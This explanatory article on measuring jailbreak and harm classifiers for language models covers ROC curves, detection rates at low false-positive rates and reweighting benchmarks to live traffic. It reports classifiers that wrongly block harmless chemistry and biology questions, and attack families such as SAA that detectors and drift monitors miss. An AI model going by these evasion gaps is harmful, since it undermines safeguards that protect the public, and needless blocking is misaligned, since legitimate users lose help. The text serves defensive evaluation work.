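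| Language model | AUC, MTK | AUC, probe | TPR at 5% FPR, MTK | TPR at 5% FPR, probe | TPR at 1% FPR, MTK | TPR at 1% FPR, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.570 | 0.705 | 0.125 | 0.363 |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 0.938 | 0.742 | 0.683 | 0.174 | 0.416 |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.608 | 0.506 | 0.160 | 0.286 |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 0.889 | 0.554 | 0.403 | 0.369 | 0.188 |

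At an FPR of 5%, the detector with the higher AUC also catches more attacks on all four models. At an FPR of 1%, however, the probe catches about twice as many attacks as the other detector on Llama-3 and Mistral, despite its lower AUC. On Llama-2, the simple text filter has an AUC of only 0.574, but at an FPR of 1% it catches an average of 17.1% of attacks, more than MTK does. About half of that average comes from SAA alone, which the filter catches every time.

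MTK's results also depend on its reference prompts. On Mistral, the detection rate for SAA varied between 0% and 100% across random selections of reference prompts, while the overall AUC stayed fairly stable. The published version of MTK uses one random seed for each language model. Out of about 50 seeds, the chosen seed had the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on the fourth, so the published AUCs are probably higher than a typical selection would give.

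Adding examples of the missed attack, the obvious fix, reduced detection of other attacks. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

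The study is limited to small language models from 2023 and 2024. The attackers used published prompts and did not adapt to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The researchers adapted GradSafe themselves for three of the models and HiddenDetect for all of them, so they warn against reading the results as a ranking of detectors. The averages also give a family with 19 prompts as much weight as one with 500.

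The figures at a 1% FPR are noisy, because 1% of the 500 harmless test prompts is only five. The actual FPRs at that setting ranged from 0.4% to 2.0% for the internal detectors. On Llama-3 the noise doesn't explain the probe's advantage over MTK, since the probe caught more attacks at a lower actual FPR.

The TPR here counts attack prompts, many of which might not have produced anything dangerous. In a manual check of 40 replies that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

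### False positives depend on the subject

An FPR is an average over harmless prompts, and some users are much more likely than others to ask questions that a classifier flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example from Anthropic, whose classifiers for chemical weapons wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a test with graduate-level questions. If a fifth of the questions on a chemistry service were like GPQA's and the rest like MMLU's, the FPR would be about 6.4%.

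These classifiers are no longer current, but the reason for the gap still matters. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues think the smaller ones did not understand the chemistry well enough. If so, a better classifier could improve the ROC curve for chemists, while a higher threshold would reduce their false alarms only by missing more attacks.

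The contrast was larger for Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But according to deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the share of prompts that went to a weaker model varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test from the same month, used 15 MMLU questions in each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked none of the questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security, 8 of 15 in college medicine, 9 in college chemistry, 11 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology. The report emphasizes that Fable 5 blocked more school biology questions than virology questions, but with only 15 in each subject, chance could explain the difference. The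 overall block rate of 36% also depends on giving the eight subjects equal weight.

Most of these blocks were correct under Anthropic's launch policy of blocking almost all biology, and they count as false positives only if the label is actual harm.

### False positives on live traffic

Anthropic has published several figures for live traffic, though they measure different things. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to red-teamers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. With an improved method and the same rules, the rate was 1.74%. The version for chemical weapons refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 than the language model did without classifiers, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

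In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a rate of 0.05% for a newer system that ran silently on live traffic. This is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, and it includes any correct flags. It still limits how high the FPR can be. If π is the prevalence,

share flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

so the FPR can't exceed the share flagged divided by 1 − π. When harm is rare, that is almost the same number. Even if every flag was wrong, the FPR was therefore only about 0.05%.

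An operator can use the same reasoning to reset a threshold without labels. If harm is rare, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic has an FPR of about 1% or less. But the operator can't tell from the share flagged how much harm the classifier misses, and the FPR can be high for a small group of prompts even when the average is low. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a graduate-level chemistry question and the classifier wrongly flags 26% of those, as the 2025 classifier did. Those errors would add only 0.026 percentage points to the share flagged, so even a classifier that flags just 0.05% of all traffic could be making them.

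A rate of 0.05% is also much stricter than the 1% used in most tests. At an FPR of 0.05% on general traffic, the invented classifier with four strata would have a TPR of 0.16, compared with 0.55 at 1%, though its AUC would still be 0.963. To show that their system works at its threshold, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack it rather than relying on an AUC. In more than 1,700 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

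Later figures for Fable 5 show the direction of change but not the FPR. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. As with the earlier drop for biology, this number alone isn't enough to tell whether the classifier got better.

### How far left should the threshold be?

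A low FPR is not always the right goal, because the best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. The operator should lower the threshold until the next false alarms cost as much as the harm they help to catch, which on the ROC curve is the point with a slope of

(1 − π) / π × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2.5 apart, which gives an AUC of 0.96. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold has an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 28%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold for the same classifier, with the same AUC, has an FPR of 11% and a TPR of 89%.

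Anthropic's choices for Fable 5 fit this pattern, because a miss in biology could be catastrophic while a false alarm only sends the user to another capable model. Anthropic says the classifier deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. The high FPR on those requests reflects a decision about how much harm each kind of error does, though Anthropic has since retrained the classifier and didn't regard the original margin as permanent.

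Many systems also use more than one threshold. In a two-stage version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, a classifier that needs little computation screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a better classifier, which made the final decision. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the probes Google uses on Gemini pass on about 8%. A false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra computation, so the first classifier can operate much further to the right on its ROC curve. Its TPR at an FPR of 10% therefore matters more than its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

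### What to report instead of the AUC, or next to it

The most direct remedy is to report the TPR at a fixed, low FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend doing this for each attack family, together with the FPR that the threshold gives on realistic traffic. The TPR at a fixed FPR still depends on the case mix, as the four-stratum example shows, and the TPR at a 1% FPR may be a poor predictor of the TPR at 0.05%. The TPR estimate is also less precise than the AUC on the same data, because only the few highest-scoring harmless prompts determine the threshold.

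A partial AUC is a compromise. It is the area under only the left end of the curve, up to a chosen FPR of α, and dividing it by α gives the average TPR over that range:

partial AUC = (1/α) ∫ ROC(t) dt, with t running from 0 to α.

The partial AUC depends less on a single threshold, but the choice of α, the highest FPR it includes, can decide the result. If every attack had the same score and 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher, much like SAA on Llama-2, the partial AUC would be 0 up to an FPR of 5% and 0.42 up to 10%. An evaluator should therefore choose α from the range of thresholds an operator would consider, before looking at the results.

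An operator whose traffic differs from the benchmark benefits most from results for each stratum. The operator can average the strata's FPRs at each threshold, weighted by each stratum's share of their own harmless traffic, then find the threshold that meets their FPR limit and average the TPRs there. This requires each stratum's rates at many thresholds. The AUCs for pairs of strata are not enough, because the threshold depends on all the harmless prompts together.

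An operator who doesn't know the mix can limit the FPR in every harmless stratum instead. Sharma and colleagues similarly chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below separate limits on ordinary conversations and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to be difficult for classifiers. Such limits can greatly reduce the TPR. In the four-stratum example, a limit of 1% on sensitive questions requires a threshold of 4.33. The FPR then stays at or below 1% for any mix of the two harmless strata, but the TPR on general traffic is only 0.10.

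The AUC can still be useful for comparing classifiers on the same data. Both classifiers face the same case mix, nobody has to agree on a threshold, and every pair of cases contributes, so smaller samples can reveal a difference. Choosing by AUC would also often give the same result as choosing by TPR at the threshold in use. The second invented classifier from an earlier section was better than the first at separating veiled requests from sensitive questions. At an FPR of 1%, the first has a TPR of 0.70 and the second 0.58 on the easy benchmark, 0.55 and 0.42 on general traffic, and 0.14 and 0.25 in the specialist service. In each setting, the classifier with the higher AUC also has the higher TPR.

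That agreement depends on the shapes of the curves, which are similar in the invented example but differ between MTK and the linear probe. When two curves cross, the one with the larger area can be lower at the threshold in use. Testing both classifiers on the same dataset doesn't prevent this, and the better classifier on that dataset may not be the better one on other traffic. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of detector and found that the best one changed with the test set. Transformer-based detectors did best overall, but a simpler word-based model remained competitive on deliberately difficult harmless prompts.

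Tehabsim and colleagues keep the AUC as a secondary measure, and it helps diagnose a low TPR. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect and MTK both missed nearly all SAA attacks at an FPR of 5%. HiddenDetect's AUC for these attacks was 0.09, so it scored most harmless prompts above them, and no threshold with an acceptable FPR would catch many of them. MTK's AUC was 0.918, so a typical attack outscored most harmless prompts. Its developers can concentrate on the small share of harmless prompts that score higher than the attacks.

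## How can the ROC curve on live traffic be estimated when harm is rare?

To measure a harm classifier's TPR on live traffic, an operator has to know how many harmful requests the classifier missed. The missed requests are mixed in with far more harmless ones that nobody has read.

Suppose a service receives a million requests and its classifier flags 5,000 of them. Reviewers read all 5,000 and find 60 harmful ones. They also read a random 5,000 of the 995,000 unflagged requests and find none. If a share p of the unflagged requests is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So when n random cases contain no harm, the 95% upper limit for the harm rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

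Here the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, so the classifier may have missed up to about 597 harmful requests. Its TPR could be anywhere from 60/657, or 9%, to 100%. The FPR is much easier to estimate. The classifier flagged 4,940 of nearly a million harmless requests, so the FPR is 0.49% whether it missed none or 597.

The rule of three approximates the exact binomial limit, which *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses to certify error rates. The exact limit also applies to samples that contain harm. If the reviewers had found one harmful request among the 5,000, the classifier could have missed up to about 944.

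To show that the TPR is at least 80%, the operator would have to rule out the classifier having missed more than 15 harmful requests. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to read about 199,000 unflagged requests and find no harmful ones.

### Why reviewing only flagged requests overstates the TPR

An operator who reviews only flagged requests has far less to review but never sees the harmful requests the classifier missed. The classifier caught every harmful request they know about, so its TPR at the threshold in use appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. In medicine, it arises when doctors order the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly for patients whose first test was positive.

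The bias is less obvious at higher thresholds. In the earlier example with three scores, 10,000 live prompts included 500 harmful ones, of which 100 scored 0.8, 135 scored 0.2 and 265 scored 0.02. If reviewers read only the prompts that score 0.2 or more, they find 235 harmful ones. A threshold that flags only the prompts scoring 0.8 then appears to have a TPR of 100/235, or 43%, but its true TPR is 100/500, or 20%. The FPR also appears too high, at 13% instead of 1.1%, because the reviewers don't count the harmless prompts that score below 0.2. The AUC is 0.65 among the reviewed prompts and 0.70 on all traffic.

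Adding requests that users have reported may reveal some misses, but it doesn't solve the problem because nobody knows what share of all misses users report.

### Sampling by score

The bias disappears if the operator chooses requests for review at random, with known probabilities, and weights the results. The probabilities can depend on the score. If request i has a probability rᵢ of review, then, with sums over the reviewed requests,

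TPR(τ) = Σ (Yᵢ / rᵢ) · [sᵢ > τ] / Σ (Yᵢ / rᵢ).

A request with a 1% chance of review counts as 100 requests. Replacing Yᵢ with 1 − Yᵢ gives the FPR. For the AUC, each pair of a harmful and a harmless request gets a weight equal to the product of the two requests' weights.

If the reviewers in the first example had found two harmful requests among the 5,000 unflagged ones, the estimate would be 398 misses, because each unflagged request in the sample represents 199. The estimated TPR would then be 60/458, or 13%. Adding up the raw counts without this weighting would give 60/62, or 97%.

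*Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) gives this kind of weighting for average prediction errors when researchers know everyone's characteristics but only some people's outcomes. The weighting requires that everyone has some chance of selection and that, among people with the same characteristics, selection is unrelated to the outcome. An operator who selects requests with a random number generator meets the second condition by design. This makes the method more trustworthy than the others in this section, which rely on assumptions about how live traffic relates to a benchmark.

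Its weakness is the large weight on low-scoring requests. The next table spends the same 10,000 reviews differently:

| Score band | Requests | Reviewed | Weight | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 4,000 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Everything lower | 975,000 | 1,000 | 975 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated TPR is 50%, and the review shows that many harmful requests score just below the threshold. The reviewers found no harmful requests in the lowest band, but finding even one would have lowered the estimate to 5.5%. By the rule of three, that band could contain up to 2,925 harmful requests.

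The lowest-scoring band can easily get too few reviews. A standard rule for estimating a total from several bands is to allocate reviews in proportion to each band's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the band's harm rate. Under this rule, even if only one in 100,000 of the lowest-scoring requests is harmful, about 65% of the reviews should go to that band.

A second classifier can help by splitting the lowest score band. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on 49 harmful prompts that one classifier scored as safe after an automated attack added misleading text. Comparing that classifier's scores with those of Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of the prompts (75.5%). A general-purpose language model, gpt-4o-mini, flagged 83.7% of them, along with 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. An operator could review most of the requests on which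 two classifiers disagree, but would still need to randomly sample the requests that both score as safe, because both miss some attacks.

Labeling errors also matter more in the lowest band. If reviewers wrongly call one in 1,000 harmless requests harmful, a random sample of 5,000 from that band will show about five misses even if the classifier missed nothing. After weighting, those five count as 995, and the estimated TPR falls from 100% to 6%. A second reviewer should therefore check every harmful label in that band. Using a language model to label requests makes a sample of 199,000 affordable but doesn't remove these errors, so its harmful labels need the same check.

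### Making a benchmark resemble live traffic

Before a launch there is no live traffic to label, and afterwards there may be too little harm in it to draw a ROC curve. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, developed methods for the medical version of this problem, in which researchers want the AUC for a population that differs from the one used to develop the model. One approach is to weight the labeled cases so that they resemble the unlabeled ones:

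AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ · [sᵢ > sⱼ] / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ.

Here i indexes the harmful benchmark cases and j the harmless ones, and a tie counts as half. The weight w is the probability that a case with these characteristics comes from live traffic, divided by the probability that it comes from the benchmark. A membership model can estimate both probabilities. If a kind of prompt makes up 2% of the benchmark and 10% of live traffic, each benchmark prompt of that kind counts five times.

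In *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021), the same approach requires the two conditions discussed earlier for text: the same characteristics must carry the same risk in both populations, and the source must cover every kind of case in the target. The model doesn't have to be correct. The paper introduces the term "prediction error modifier" for a characteristic associated with the size of a model's errors. For a harm classifier, likely examples are the language, length and subject of a prompt. If prediction error modifiers differ in frequency between the populations, unweighted results will be misleading.

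De Jong and colleagues used similar weights to compare eight models for deep vein thrombosis across 12 validation datasets. How well the models discriminated varied less between datasets after weighting, so case mix explained part of the variation. But in their simulations, the estimates were unbiased only when the membership model allowed for non-linear effects and the second condition held.

With text, the membership model can fail without warning. Leong tried to estimate weights from classifiers' embeddings, the hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent each prompt. For three of the four classifiers, a logistic regression separated the old prompts from the new ones perfectly, so every old prompt received the minimum weight the method allowed. Because the weights were all equal, the reweighted result was essentially the same as the original.

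The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, was misleading here. It equals (Σw)² / Σw², the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision, and a low value is normally the warning sign. Here it was 300 out of 300 because the weights barely varied. Reducing Llama Guard's embeddings to 32 dimensions made the weights vary, but the effective sample size fell to about 20.

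Leong also randomly split prompts from a single source into two groups. The logistic regression, fitted to one classifier's embeddings, memorized individual prompts. It distinguished the groups with 94% accuracy on the prompts used to fit it, but its AUC on other prompts was 0.53, close to chance. An evaluator should test the membership model on held-out cases and base the weights on a few characteristics that affect the classifier's errors.

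### Predicting the missing labels

Instead of weighting the benchmark, an evaluator can use it to estimate m(x), the probability that a live request with characteristics x is harmful. The sum of m(x) over the flagged live requests, divided by the sum over all live requests, estimates the TPR. This is the outcome-model approach, which an earlier section applied to the AUC. Like reweighting with wrong weights, it fails if m is wrong.

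A doubly robust estimator combines the two. For the TPR, Steingrimsson and colleagues (2024) use

TPR(τ) = {Σ_live m(x)·[s > τ] + Σ_benchmark w(x)(Y − m(x))·[s > τ]} / {Σ_live m(x) + Σ_benchmark w(x)(Y − m(x))}.

The first sum in each half is the outcome-model estimate. The second corrects it by adding m's errors on the benchmark, weighted to resemble live traffic. These errors average out to zero if m is right, and the correction removes the bias if m is wrong but the weights are right. With enough data, the estimate is therefore correct if either m or the weights are right.

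They applied all three methods to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The labeled data came from two screening trials, and the target population was everyone in the United States who met one trial's entry criteria. A national survey included 219 such people, who represent about 8.5 million.

| | Trials pooled | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.680 | 0.689 |
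| TPR | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| FPR | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

At the same threshold, the estimated TPR rose by more than 0.2 and the FPR by even more, but an evaluator who transported only the AUC would have missed this because the AUC hardly changed. People in the target population had smoked for longer on average, so their predicted risks were presumably higher whether or not they developed cancer.

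Nobody can check these estimates, because the survey has no cancer diagnoses. The three methods agree closely, which suggests that the details of the models for m and w matter little here. But all three assume that people with the same characteristics have the same risk in the trials as in the country as a whole, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

### When the chance of harm has changed

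For harm classifiers, the shared assumption is usually false, because benchmarks contain far more harm than live traffic even among prompts on the same subject. An invented benchmark shows how much this can matter:

| Subject | Benchmark prompts | Harmful in the benchmark | Share of live traffic | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1,000 | 100 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Sensitive | 1,000 | 900 | 5% | 0.60 |

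The benchmark TPR is 0.63. Reweighting to the live mix of subjects counts each everyday prompt 1.9 times and each sensitive prompt 0.1 times. The 100 harmful everyday prompts then count as 190 and the 900 harmful sensitive prompts as 90, which raises the TPR to 0.80. But these weights imply that 14% of live traffic is harmful.

If only 0.1% of live traffic is harmful, the evaluator can divide the odds of harm for both sensitive and everyday prompts by the same factor, here about 548, as in the earlier correction for prevalence. This lowers the estimated TPR to 0.66. On the benchmark, the harm rate is nine times as high for sensitive prompts as for everyday ones, but the odds are 81 times as high. The division preserves the ratio of the odds, and rates nearly equal odds when harm is rare, so sensitive prompts make up 81% of the harmful live traffic rather than 32%.

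An evaluator who doesn't know the prevalence can run a sensitivity analysis. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2023) multiply the odds by a factor e^η, where η = 0 means nothing has changed. The evaluator can't determine η from unlabeled live data, so they pick a plausible range of prevalences, find the η for each and report how much the result varies.

In this example, any prevalence from 0.01% to 1% gives a TPR of 0.66 or 0.67. This range is misleadingly narrow because it covers only changes that affect sensitive and everyday prompts equally. If the odds of harm fell five times further for sensitive prompts than for everyday ones, the TPR would be 0.76.

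Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, allow the odds to change by a different factor in each group. They divide the characteristics into group features X₁, such as the subject or the platform, and the remaining features X₂, and assume that

P(X₂ | Y, X₁) is the same in both populations.

For a harm classifier, this means that harmful prompts on a given subject look the same in live traffic as on the benchmark, and so do harmless ones, but the harmful share can change separately for each subject. The method first estimates the chance of harm from the labeled data. It then looks for group-specific factors that make the reweighted labeled data match the unlabeled data, and calculates the ROC curve and AUC from the result.

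Suppose there is one group and one threshold, and 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless benchmark prompts score above it. If those rates also hold in live traffic and 14% of live prompts score above the threshold, the live prevalence must be (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. This calculation needs no live labels, but when harm is rare, a small error in the assumed rates can change the estimate by more than the true prevalence. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, only 10.08% of live prompts will score above the threshold. If the live FPR is 10.1% instead of 10%, the estimated prevalence more than doubles, to 0.22%.

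The method also requires that every kind of case in the labeled data has a chance of harm strictly between 0 and 1. A benchmark assembled from separate malicious and benign collections is likely to fail this requirement, because the text of a prompt often shows which collection it came from, and therefore its label. Cheng and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and a semi-synthetic set of bird photographs, so its accuracy on prompts is unknown.

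### Kinds of request that the benchmark lacks

Weighting cannot correct for a stratum that is missing from the benchmark, because it only changes how much the existing cases count. An outcome model will still return a probability for prompts in that stratum, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of prompts.

Without new labels, an evaluator can only calculate limits on the TPR, and even that requires guessing how much of the harmful traffic comes from new attacks. For example, if a new jailbreak accounts for 30% of harmful live traffic and the TPR on the other 70% is 0.80, the overall TPR is between 0.56 (if the classifier never catches the jailbreak) and 0.86 (if it always does).

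Combining several benchmarks helps, because each kind of request then only needs to appear in at least one of them. The other option is to narrow the claim. In the lung cancer example, the researchers restricted the target population to people who could have joined one of the trials. A developer could similarly report a TPR for English prompts under 1,000 words and label a separate sample of the remaining live traffic.

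### Can monitoring show when the estimate is out of date?

An estimated ROC curve describes traffic at one time, so operators need to notice when that traffic changes. Leong tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares a classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a limit. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

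That result provides little evidence about rare harm. Each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the monitor detected a huge change in the scores rather than a loss of accuracy. In a simulation with a smaller change, the monitor reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of the prompts came from the new source. It would almost certainly miss a rise in the rate of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%.

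The monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic was more varied and included code, creative writing and long conversations. Recalibrating the monitor on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The monitor did worst against successful attacks. Leong streamed 22 attack prompts that a classifier had wrongly given low scores, and that classifier's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A monitor that relies on these scores is less able to detect attacks the more their scores resemble those of harmless traffic.

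Priye and colleagues compared a shift in prevalence with a change in the relationship between input and label. They tested models that identify what a user is asking for and answer only when confident enough. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the share of answers that were correct under the old policy fell to 75.3%. Reweighting by the exact change in prevalence restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of its answers were correct.

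In the other test, the input distribution stayed the same, but some confident answers that had been correct became wrong. Reweighting couldn't help because every weight was 1. At a severity of 5%, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the policy answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, no repetition produced a policy that met the target. A monitor that labeled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

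For a harm classifier, the second kind of change could be a new policy or a new way of disguising harmful prompts that leaves the measured characteristics of prompts unchanged. Detecting it requires new labels and takes longer when samples are small.

### One-off or recurring validation?

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing external validation of medical models with recurring local validation, in which each hospital repeatedly tests the model on its own patients. They argue that success at one hospital doesn't guarantee success at another, because patient data differ between places and change over time. Developers also update models more often now, so an old validation may have tested a version that is no longer in use.

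In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) agree that performance will vary, and add that hospitals also measure things differently. But variation is also a reason to keep external validations. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024) uses a registry of cardiovascular models to study how much the AUC differs between validations of the same model, and how researchers should adjust their expectations for a new setting. This approach requires results from many places.

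When a service has few harmful cases, its AUC estimate can be improved by combining it with results from other services. Suppose a classifier's AUC on other services averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its AUC on a new service is measured at 0.80 with a standard error of 0.05. The two figures should then get equal weight, and the best estimate is about 0.85. This assumes that the new service resembles the others. If its users are unusual, the local figure should count for more.

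The case for keeping both local validation and an outside benchmark is stronger for harm classifiers than in medicine. A company's own traffic may contain no bioweapons requests in a given month, so the company can't learn from local validation alone whether the classifier would catch one. An outside benchmark can supply hundreds of such requests, but the company still needs its own traffic to estimate how many legitimate virology questions its customers ask and how often the classifier will block them.

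### What an evaluation should publish

Other operators can reweight results by stratum to match their own traffic, as the previous section explained, but they can't reweight a single AUC. A table of each case's score, label, stratum and probability of selection is therefore the most useful thing to publish. The prompts can stay private. If even that table is too sensitive, counts above and below many thresholds in each stratum are almost as good. Sadatsafavi and colleagues provide code that calculates how likely a positive or negative result is to be right elsewhere. It needs only the four counts from one threshold, the new prevalence and a choice of assumption.

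Readers also need to know several things that the scores don't show:

- how the evaluator defined harm and each stratum, and which kinds of request are missing;
- where the harmful and harmless cases came from, and whether the labelers could see the score or the source;
- the prevalence in the sample, and the data used for any calibration;
- the classifier's version, the threshold in use and the dates of the traffic;
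- how many cases produced no valid score, and how the evaluator counted them.

Missing scores can distort a ROC curve. Leong found that some reasoning models used as classifiers spent their whole output limit on reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded a default score. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the simple harmless prompts, and about 117 tokens for half of the harmful prompts with attack text. At limits between those two, missing scores would be more common among the harmful prompts.

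Finer strata make reweighting more accurate, but each stratum needs enough cases. Priye and colleagues calculate how many decisions are needed for an 80% chance of certifying that at least 90% of a system's decisions are correct. If the true figure is 95%, a single group needs 179 decisions, and fifty groups need 450 each. If the true figure is 91%, the fifty groups need 13,407 each.
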